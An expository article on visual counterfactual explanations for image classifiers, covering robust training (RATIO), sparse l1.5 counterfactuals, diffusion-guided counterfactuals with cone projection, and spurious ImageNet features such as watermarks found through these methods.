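$$x^{(t)} = \underset{\|z-x\|\le\varepsilon}{\arg\max}\; p_t(z)$$

A targeted adversarial attack solves the same problem as generating a visual counterfactual. The resulting image is useful as an explanation only if a person can see features of the target class in it.

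### Noise from ordinary classifiers, features from robust ones

Suppose cats and dogs differ in ear shape by 2 units and in a faint fur texture by 0.1. Within each species, ear shape varies a lot and the texture hardly varies, so ordinary training gives the texture a large weight. An attacker who can change each measurement by up to 0.2 can give a dog the texture of a cat, which changes the prediction while the picture looks the same.

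During adversarial training with a budget of 0.2, the attacker can reverse the texture on every training image, so the network has to rely on the ears instead. Changing its prediction from dog to cat then requires a visible change to the ears.

Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, found this pattern in real networks. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the search reached very high confidence in the target class at once and added only fine-grained noise. On robust networks, it produced pointed ears for cats, wheels for cars and antlers for deer. They allowed the search to make $\ell_2$ changes of up to 3, although they had trained the robust networks to resist changes of at most 0.5. Adversarial training gives no guarantees at such distances, so the recognisable features that appear there are an empirical finding.

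### RATIO

Adversarial training does not cure overconfidence on unfamiliar images, which matters here because a user reads the confidence next to each counterfactual. The method of Augustin and colleagues, RATIO (Robustness via Adversarial Training on In- and Out-distribution), therefore adds the worst-case outlier training of ACET. With the cross-entropy loss $L$, it minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|z-x\|_2\le\varepsilon_i} L(y, z)\right] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{u}\left[\max_{\|z-u\|_2\le\varepsilon_o} L(\text{uniform}, z)\right]$$

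The first term is adversarial training on task images $x$. The second pushes the classifier's predictions towards equal class probabilities for every image near an outlier $u$. On CIFAR-10 the group set $\varepsilon_o$ to 1 and $\varepsilon_i$ to 0.25 or 0.5, and took the outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images.

The table gives results on CIFAR-10, with robust accuracy at an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5. For the attacked AUROC, each OOD image can change by up to 1.0.

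| Training | Accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attacked AUROC | Average confidence on OOD images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2% | 0.0% | 0.016 | 62.0% |
| ACET | 94.1% | 52.3% | 0.819 | 39.1% |
| Adversarial, 0.5 | 90.8% | 70.4% | 0.574 | 55.8% |
| Adversarial, 0.25 | 94.0% | 65.0% | 0.420 | 55.2% |
| RATIO, 0.25 | 93.5% | 70.5% | 0.843 | 33.9% |

RATIO with a training budget of 0.25 matched the robustness of adversarial training at 0.5 and was 2.7 points more accurate. Augustin and colleagues suggest that the outliers act as extra training data, since both terms of the loss train the network to keep its output constant within a small ball. The method lost more accuracy on CIFAR-100, where it reached 74.4% compared with 81.5% for ordinary training.

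On CIFAR-10 photographs, the counterfactuals from RATIO looked about as good as those from plain adversarial training. But when the search started from an unfamiliar image, the adversarially trained network became confident before clear class features were visible, while RATIO's confidence mostly rose only after they had appeared.

The group judged these images by eye. *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space* (Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) later supported the result with measurements on CIFAR-10. It used the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of two sets of images as a standard network represents them. A lower FID means the sets are more similar. For $\ell_2$ counterfactuals that started from unfamiliar images, a RATIO network had an FID of 26.0, while a larger adversarially trained network had 53.9, although it was slightly more robust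 (81.7% against 79.9%). The comparison may favour RATIO, because the unfamiliar image the paper shows comes from Tiny Images, on which RATIO was trained.

### Sparse changes with an l1.5 ball

On larger ImageNet photographs, the $\ell_2$ budget caused a new problem. Turning a cougar into a cheetah also altered the background, which has nothing to do with either animal. The $\ell_1$ budget had the opposite fault, changing a few single pixels to extreme colours. Boreiko and colleagues chose a norm between the two, $\ell_{1.5}$:

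$$\|\delta\|_{1.5} = \Big(\sum_i |\delta_i|^{1.5}\Big)^{1/1.5}$$

The best small change under each norm explains the difference. If $w_i$ is the gradient for pixel value $i$, the change that raises the target probability fastest within an $\ell_p$ ball has

$$|\delta_i| \propto |w_i|^{1/(p-1)}$$

as long as no value reaches black or white. Take three pixel values with gradients 10, 5 and 1. Under $\ell_2$ the changes are in the ratio 1 : 0.5 : 0.1, so the weak third value still moves noticeably, and an ImageNet photograph has a great many such values in its background. Under $\ell_{1.5}$ the exponent is 2 and the ratio is 1 : 0.25 : 0.01. Under $\ell_1$ the whole budget goes to the first value until it reaches its limit, which produces the odd colours.

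PGD cannot use this ball because there is no efficient way to project onto it. The group therefore adapted the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, which needs no projection. Each iteration works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient at the current image $x^k$.
2. Find the image $s^k$ in the whole ball, with valid pixel values, that would be best if the classifier were linear with this gradient. Boreiko and colleagues derived a fast exact solution.
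3. Move part of the way towards it: $x^{k+1} = (1-\gamma^k)\,x^k + \gamma^k s^k$.

The new image lies between two allowed images, so it is allowed too. The step fraction is $\gamma^k = M/(2+\sqrt{k})$, where $M$ starts at 2. If $M$ stays at 2, the fraction falls from 1 at the first step to 0.4 at $k = 9$ and 0.2 at $k = 64$. The algorithm, called Auto-Frank-Wolfe, multiplies $M$ by 0.75 whenever Auto-PGD's conditions for halving its step size hold. With 75 iterations, it reached a higher target probability than every fixed schedule the group tried.

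Boreiko and colleagues showed 18 machine learning researchers counterfactuals for 94 images and asked which ones looked realistic, had meaningful features of the target class, and changed the image subtly but understandably. In the table, overlap measures how well the changed pixels coincide with the object's outline, where 1 is perfect.

| Norm | Realistic | Meaningful | Subtle | Average FID | Overlap with the object |
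|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_1$ | 23.5% | 37.5% | 34.7% | 22.6 | 0.05 |
| $\ell_{1.5}$ | 38.2% | 63.1% | 49.1% | 14.8 | 0.38 |
| $\ell_2$ | 33.8% | 64.0% | 41.5% | 15.5 | 0.35 |

The $\ell_{1.5}$ ball is clearly better than $\ell_1$ and modestly better than $\ell_2$. The group reports that the improvements over $\ell_2$ in realism and subtlety are statistically significant, but their test treats every answer as independent, which is wrong because 18 people judged the same pictures. People usually found even the best method's images unrealistic.

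The method also works only on robust classifiers. Boreiko and colleagues mostly used a ResNet-50 trained to resist $\ell_2$ changes and then fine-tuned for several norms. Its accuracy was 57.5%, compared with 76.0% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Few people would deploy the less accurate network, so explaining its predictions has limited practical value.

### Diffusion models and the cone projection

*Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues, 2022) extended the approach to ordinary classifiers using a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from images in many small steps. The method adds noise to the original photograph up to step 100 of 200, and the diffusion model then removes it. Each denoising step includes a push towards the target class and a push back towards the original image. The method scales both pushes to the same length before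 weighting them, so the same settings work for different images and classifiers. Because the classifier was not trained on noisy images, it receives the diffusion model's current estimate of the clean image.

With an ordinary classifier this still produced almost no visible change, because its gradient is too noisy to guide the process. The group's solution is to use the gradient of a second, robust classifier, but to bend it towards the gradient of the classifier they want to explain. Let $v$ be the target classifier's gradient and $w$ the robust one's. If the angle between them is at most $\alpha$, the method uses $w$ unchanged. Otherwise it projects $w$ onto the cone of directions within $\alpha$ of $v$:

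$$g = \langle u, w\rangle\, u, \qquad u = \cos\alpha\,\frac{v}{\|v\|} + \sin\alpha\,\frac{w_\perp}{\|w_\perp\|}, \qquad w_\perp = w - \frac{\langle w, v\rangle}{\langle v, v\rangle}\,v$$

Here $w_\perp$ is the part of $w$ perpendicular to $v$. Augustin and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 30°. Suppose the image has two pixels, with $v = (1, 0)$ and $w = (1, 1.73)$, which are 60° apart. Then $w_\perp = (0, 1.73)$ and $u = (0.87, 0.5)$. Since $\langle u, w\rangle = 1.73$, the projected gradient is $g = (1.5, 0.87)$, which is 30° from $v$. A small step along $g$ raises the target classifier's log-probability 87% as fast as an equally long step along $w$.

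Augustin and colleagues state that the projected gradient always raises the target classifier's probability. Under their formula, it does so only if the two gradients are less than 120° apart. For example, $w = (-1, 0.5)$ gives $g = (-0.53, -0.31)$, which lowers the probability. Such large angles are probably rare, because unrelated directions in a space of nearly 200,000 pixel values are almost perpendicular.

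The cone's angle is a compromise. At 15° or less, the images often showed no features of the target class, while at 30° or more they all did. But a wider cone would let the robust classifier influence the images more, and the purpose is to explain the other classifier.

The group compared the method with the $\ell_{1.5}$ method and with Blended Diffusion, an image editor they adapted for the purpose. In a user study, 20 researchers rated 44 changes.

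| Measure | Diffusion method | $\ell_{1.5}$ method | Blended Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningful | 62.0% | 48.4% | 38.7% |
| Realistic | 34.7% | 24.6% | 52.2% |
| Subtle | 45.0% | 50.6% | 31.0% |
| FID | 17.6 | 25.6 | 27.9 |
| Average confidence in the target class | 0.932 | 0.945 | 0.825 |
| $\ell_{1.5}$ distance from the original | 293 | 139 | 722 |

Blended Diffusion leads in that row partly because an image that hardly differs from a photograph looks realistic. Asked to turn a siamang into a gorilla, it left the picture essentially unchanged, and 80% of users found the result realistic but only 20% found it meaningful. Augustin and colleagues compared each set of counterfactuals only with photographs of the target classes, to keep unchanged images from scoring well on FID. The unaltered originals score 41.5 on this test.

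All the numbers in the table come from a robust ResNet-50, for which the method does not need the cone projection. For ordinary classifiers, the paper shows example images but reports no user ratings. The study is therefore evidence for the diffusion model's image quality, but not for the claim that the method can explain any classifier.

### Spurious features in ImageNet

Both methods exposed features unrelated to the class. When Boreiko and colleagues altered images of other objects to show Granny Smith apples, text-like marks kept appearing. They found watermarks on 90 of the class's 1,300 training images, 53 of them from the picture agency iStockphoto.

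They then pasted that watermark onto the test images. The robust network's precision for Granny Smith, the share of images it labels Granny Smith that show the apple, fell from 61.1% to 43.8%. Precision also fell from 90.3% to 53.2% for an ordinary ResNet-50, and from 90.3% to 68.3% for a much more accurate EfficientNet. This is the best evidence in either paper that a counterfactual can reveal something true about a classifier, because the watermark changed predictions on ordinary photographs, and did so even in networks that weren't used to generate the counterfactuals.

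When a photograph of a coral reef was altered toward the target "tiger shark", a shark appeared, but the target "white shark" produced only a grid, probably because many training photographs of white sharks show the bars of a diver's cage. Counterfactuals for the tench, a fish that anglers often hold up for the camera, contained human hands and faces.

The diffusion method reproduced the shark and tench results and added two more. Flowers raised confidence in "bee", and a tiger's face raised confidence in "tiger cat", a class of domestic cat whose training images include real tigers.

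### Does the image explain the target classifier?

A feature in a diffusion counterfactual could come from the target classifier, from the robust classifier that helps guide the process, or from the diffusion model. The diffusion model learned without class labels, so it has no direct information about the target class. It may still add things that often appear together in photographs.

Augustin and colleagues have some evidence that the robust classifier does not strongly influence the images. When they swapped in three different robust networks, the images changed no more than they did between random seeds. But all three had learned from ImageNet with the same kind of fine-tuning, so they may share features. The Granny Smith case is more convincing because the text appeared in counterfactuals for the robust ResNet-50 but not in those for two ordinary networks, even though the same ResNet-50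 supplied the guiding gradient. Its features therefore do not automatically carry over to counterfactuals for other classifiers.

Väth, Frühwald and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, ran a more systematic test. They took 50 photographs from each of six ImageNet classes, altered them to look like a similar class, such as cheetah into leopard, and used other trained classifiers as judges of whether the results belonged to that class. They also generated explanations for an untrained AlexNet with random weights. The table shows four of their seven classifiers, and its judge columns give the average rate across the four or five judges.

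| Classifier explained | Own prediction is the target class | Judges agree, with cone | Judges agree, without cone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 84% | 71% | 71% |
| Swin (transformer) | 90% | 45% | 12% |
| ConvNeXt | 95% | 40% | 8% |
| AlexNet with random weights | 0% | 19% | 1% |

The robust classifier was the only one whose counterfactuals the judges usually accepted. Most of the ordinary classifiers assigned nearly all of their own counterfactuals to the intended class, but the judges accepted fewer than half of them. Väth and colleagues argue that this should count against the classifiers, not the method, because it shows that the classifiers rely on features that don't define the class.

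The results for the random network weaken that defence. Its gradient contains no information about leopards, yet the judges found the target class in 19% of its images. Without the cone projection the rate was 1%, so the features came from the robust classifier. For ConvNeXt, the rate was 40% with the projection and 8% without it. Comparing 19% with 40% suggests that up to half of the visible class change for ConvNeXt could have occurred without any useful information from ConvNeXt.

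Väth and colleagues recommend discarding every counterfactual that the target classifier does not assign to the target class. This would remove all the images from the random network, but it doesn't solve the problem for ConvNeXt. Without the projection, ConvNeXt still assigned about 83% of its images to the target class, although the judges saw the class in very few of them. Details that nobody notices can change its prediction, while the robust classifier adds the visible features. A user who sees a new feature in such an image should treat it as a hypothesis and test it on real photographs, as Boreiko and colleagues did with the watermark.

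The judges are also classifiers and can make the same mistakes, and the test used only a few classes. The results were even worse for pairs of unrelated classes, such as an animal and a dish of food.

### Methods without a robust classifier

*Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2023) presents ACE, the closest competing method, which works without a robust classifier. ACE runs PGD on the image, but a diffusion model adds a little noise and removes it before the classifier receives the result. This filtering removes fine-grained adversarial noise, so the attack has to make larger, more meaningful changes. ACE then marks the regions that changed most, regenerates only those and copies the rest from the original.

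On photographs of faces and traffic scenes, ACE changed the prediction at least 95% of the time. It was less reliable on the three pairs of ImageNet classes that Jeanneret and colleagues tried, where it succeeded 47% to 97% of the time, depending on the pair and the distance measure. They write that there is still no suitable test for data this complex.

They also tested their explanations on real photographs. Counterfactuals for a face classifier suggested that it associates frowning with old age and high cheekbones with smiling. When one person frowned in a photograph, the prediction changed from young to old, and the classifier labelled an unsmiling person with high cheekbones as smiling. Red make-up on the cheeks further raised its confidence that the person was smiling. These are single cases, but they test the classifier directly, without generated images.

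Recent work mostly tries to make the edits more local or to avoid relying on outside models. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (Luu, Le et al., 2025) first uses an existing explanation method to find the region that matters, then combines a pruned adversarial gradient of the target classifier with a diffusion model. It needs no robust classifier. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko et al., 2026) builds the classifier into the diffusion model through a layer of human-readable concepts. This removes the question of whether the edits show the classifier's features or another model's, but the developer has to adopt the new classifier because the method cannot explain an existing one.

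*FiRe* (2026) points out that errors in estimating the clean image during denoising can make the classifier's gradients unstable, a weakness that also affects the Tübingen method. Its comparison excludes methods that use text prompts or other supervision, because these draw on information from outside the classifier.

Researchers also disagree about what to measure. According to *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025), evaluations have concentrated on small changes and good image quality, which is true of most of the figures from Tübingen. Its example is a classifier that stops labelling a person blond if the hair gets darker, as expected, but also if the person grows a beard. A developer who looks at a single realistic, minimal counterfactual may see only the darker hair and miss the beard.
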